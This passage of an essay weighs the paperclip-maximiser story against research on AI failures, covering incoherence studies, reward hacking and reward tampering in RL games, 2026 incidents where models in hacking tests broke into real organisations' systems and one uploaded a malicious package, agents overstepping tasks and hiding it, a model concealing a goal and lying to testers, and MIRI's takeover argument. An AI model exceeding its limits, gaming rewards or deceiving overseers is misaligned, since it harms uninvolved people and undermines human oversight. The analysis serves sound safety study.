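Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models multiple-choice questions, software bugs to fix and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer and produce more scattered answers, the researchers also split the attempts at each science question and each bug into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about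 as successful on average.

Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

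These results count against the idea that an AI pursues a wrong goal more steadily as it gets smarter. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to be more like industrial accidents. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 60 to 5 and variance from 40 to 15, incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.75, although total error falls from 100 to 20.

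The tasks also had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not meaningfully aimed the models at wrong ones, so most of the errors were probably failures of ability. If developers reward the wrong thing, more capable models will get closer to it, and Hägele and colleagues worry that the part of the bias caused by the wrong reward would then dominate. Bostrom's version of the paperclip story describes this situation.

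Scatter can also be reduced. Averaging 32 answers to a question cuts the variance to about a thirty-second and leaves the bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because its actions can't always be undone. But it can still check a plan several times before carrying it out, and a developer who wants reliable agents has good reason to make it do so.

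Hägele and colleagues add a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave over time involve steadily optimising one fixed objective. This is true, but it has the same weakness as the claim that most possible goals lead to power-seeking, because developers don't pick systems at random. Factories make millions of working calculators, even though almost all possible arrangements of a calculator's parts wouldn't work.

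*BioBlue* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about whether failing models look like maximisers. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose followed a model through one long task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues compared many attempts at the same task. A model that pursued one goal to excess in one attempt and a different goal in the next would look like a maximiser within each attempt, but like a hot mess when the attempts were compared.

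### What training by reward adds

Reinforcement learning is the part of training most likely to produce something like the agent in the stories, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes. One used a proxy in place of the real aim, one let the model tamper with its own reward, one had rules that applied only in some contexts, and one let the model grade its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

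This is outer misalignment on a small scale, and the tampering game resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The researchers built the loopholes deliberately, so the games show what models learn when a loophole exists, but not how often real training contains one. A model can also learn a trick that raises its score without coming to value the score itself.

Habits learned in such training can carry over to other tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for its winnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also behaved more selfishly in tasks it had not been trained on, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say.

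So what a model learns from a reward in one task can carry over to others, which matters for any argument that a goal that is harmless in training will stay harmless elsewhere. But the model became more selfish in general, rather than developing a specific drive to win prisoner's dilemmas, and this looks more like a change of character than a single final goal.

### Agents that left their tests

Incidents in 2026 provide evidence from outside the laboratory, although some began in laboratory tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A fourth case was disclosed on 9 September.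 According to Infosecurity Magazine, an automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million found no others.

The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. They also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released models. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide this. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

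These cases resemble the paperclip story in one important respect, because the models pursued a narrow task at the expense of people who had nothing to do with it. They did not have to hate those people or want anything unusual. But their testers had set the task, and there is no sign that the models were gathering resources for a purpose of their own. Similarly, soldiers who fire live rounds in what they have been told is an exercise may be dangerously careless, especially if they ignore signs that the town is inhabited, but they are not carrying out a secret plan.

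Concealment would be closer to what the stories predict, since a maximiser that is still weak should hide whatever would make people switch it off. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a running list of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and was in some way deceptive about it. These cases show that agents sometimes hide what they have done, but not how often, because METR collected them when something had gone wrong. An agent might also hide what it did only to get its current work accepted, which doesn't require a goal that lasts beyond the task.

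### Is the story about the wrong kind of machine?

A sceptic could accept all of this evidence and still conclude that the maximiser is a poor guide to these models. They have many preferences instead of one, pursue them unevenly, and do the most damage when they are careless. Erik J. Larson goes further in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), arguing that thought experiments like Bostrom's reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears.

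Larson compares these thought experiments with older ones. In 1714 the philosopher Leibniz imagined a thinking machine large enough to walk around inside, and argued that a visitor would find only parts pushing against each other and nothing to explain a perception. At sixteen, Einstein wondered what the world would look like to someone running alongside a beam of light, a question that eventually led him to special relativity.

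Einstein's example suggests an answer to the objection. The image of the runner led to a theory that made predictions people could check, and nobody accepts relativity because the image is vivid. The paperclip story has also led to predictions, for instance that capable agents will object to having their goals changed, and researchers have begun to check them. Larson's thesis is a fair warning against treating the story itself as evidence, but it doesn't show that the predictions are false.

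Defenders of the story can also argue that today's models are early versions of systems that will be more like a maximiser, or that the danger never depended on the AI having a single simple goal.

### Could training make a goal simpler?

The argument that models could turn into maximisers is speculative, and some of the researchers who discuss it don't endorse it. The argument starts from the idea that understanding something means finding a shorter description of it. An astronomer who knows the law of gravity can replace a long table of planetary positions with a few equations. If minds become more intelligent by compressing what they store, they might compress their goals as well as their beliefs.

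The goals that are shortest to describe might closely resemble the paperclip maximiser's. Scoring each object separately and adding up the scores is simpler than tracking how the objects relate to each other. A goal that applies everywhere is also simpler than a goal of making paperclips in one room, because it doesn't have to define where the room ends. An agent whose goal had both features would want as many copies as possible of some small pattern, wherever it could put them. Some utilitarians have reasoned their way to a similar goal. They began by valuing many things, decided that only pleasure mattered, and now imagine filling the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most of it.

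Developers would expect training to correct such a change, because it would lead to bad behaviour and low scores. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* gives a reason why it might not. A capable AI that wanted paperclips would pursue maximum reward during training, because otherwise its developers would modify it and it would never make any. A capable AI with a different goal would do the same. Training would then select for ability but not for any particular goal, so even a slight pressure towards simplicity could decide which goal survived.

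This step requires an AI that already has a long-term goal and can hide it. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment by Anthropic as evidence that hiding is possible. A model that had been given secret instructions in training didn't reveal them during evaluations, and it worked out, not very competently, when to lie so that its testers would release it. Because the researchers had put the secret there, the experiment is evidence that a model can conceal a goal, but not that ordinary training produces one to conceal. Capable models state similar preferences, but that doesn't refute the argument either, because the argument implies that models with different goals will behave alike while people are training them.

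The argument's weak point is the word "simpler", because a better understanding of the world can shorten the description of a goal without changing what the agent wants. Suppose an AI has to choose one of the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and later learns what an even number is. It can now describe its goal more briefly, but the same five numbers still satisfy it.

Some goals do have to change. A person who wants to reach the edge of the Earth, and then learns that the Earth is round, has to give up the goal or replace it, perhaps with something simple, such as going into space. This is an example of what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. But a new picture of the world can also make a goal more complicated, as in his corridor example.

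A more intelligent mind can also have more goals. A dog wants more kinds of things than a worm does, and people want things that a dog could not imagine. An agent that noticed its goals becoming simpler would also have a reason to prevent it, just as a paperclip maximiser has a reason to keep wanting paperclips. But it couldn't do so if the simplification happened early in training, before it was able to notice. Nobody has yet shown that such simplification happens. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more consistent preferences, but did not measure whether those preferences are simpler.

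### A case that needs no simple goal

MIRI's current argument that AI would cause human extinction does not depend on an AI wanting only one thing. The argument starts with behaviour. MIRI calls an AI goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whatever is going on inside it. The chess program Stockfish is a simple example. It changes its plans when its opponent does something unexpected, but it keeps playing to win, even against a beginner.

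People often object that ChatGPT doesn't seem to pursue anything the way a maximiser would. MIRI answers that these people also tend to notice that ChatGPT is bad at long projects, and that the two observations are connected. Long projects run into obstacles, and only a system that keeps finding ways round them will finish. Companies want AI that can finish, so they will build more persistent systems. MIRI saw an early sign of this in OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead than earlier models and gave up less easily.

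MIRI argues that developers can't choose what these systems will be persistent about. It thinks inner misalignment is a more basic problem than choosing a bad goal, because developers are still far from being able to give an AI any particular goal. It compares training with natural selection, which in effect selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a liking for sweet and fatty food. That liking was a good proxy for nutrition until people invented junk food.

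The last step in the argument is that almost any such goals would be deadly in a superintelligence. An AI with sixteen goals, none of which included people, would have just as much use for the Earth's matter as an AI with one, and just as much reason to remove people who might build a rival. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at over 90% unless governments respond aggressively, and they want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

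The evidence from 2026 partly fits the first step. The models that broke into real systems treated a boundary as one more obstacle, as MIRI would have predicted. But Hägele and colleagues found that models become less consistent as their tasks get longer, whereas MIRI expects AI that is good at long tasks to be more single-minded. Both could be right if the models in the experiment were not yet good at long tasks. In that case the trend should reverse as models improve, which researchers can check.

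Critics also object to the inference that an AI able to complete long projects will behave as goal-driven agents generally do. By the same reasoning, whales would lay eggs, because they live in the sea and most animals that live in the sea lay eggs. The reasoning fails because it treats whales as typical of a much broader category and ignores how they differ from the rest of it. Similarly, an AI that can build a hospital is goal-oriented in MIRI's sense. Even if most possible goal-oriented agents would seize power, building a hospital doesn't require it, and human contractors build hospitals without doing so.

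This objection is partly right, since MIRI can't show that competence leads to conquest by definition alone. But a hospital builder has to deal with dishonest suppliers, squatters and officials who want bribes, so it needs some ability to overcome people who get in its way. A human contractor is kept from threatening honest officials too by the other things they care about and by the police. Developers can train an AI to show the same restraint, and it usually does. They can't yet tell whether it has learned to respect the official in all cases or only when someone could punish it.

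Tests may not reveal this either. MIRI compares such tests to giving people power in a board game, while the players know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. In Anthropic's incidents, the models were supposed to think they were in a game, but the consequences were real. The incidents reveal something about how those models act when they believe nothing is at stake, but much less about how a far more capable system would act if it knew that everything was at stake.
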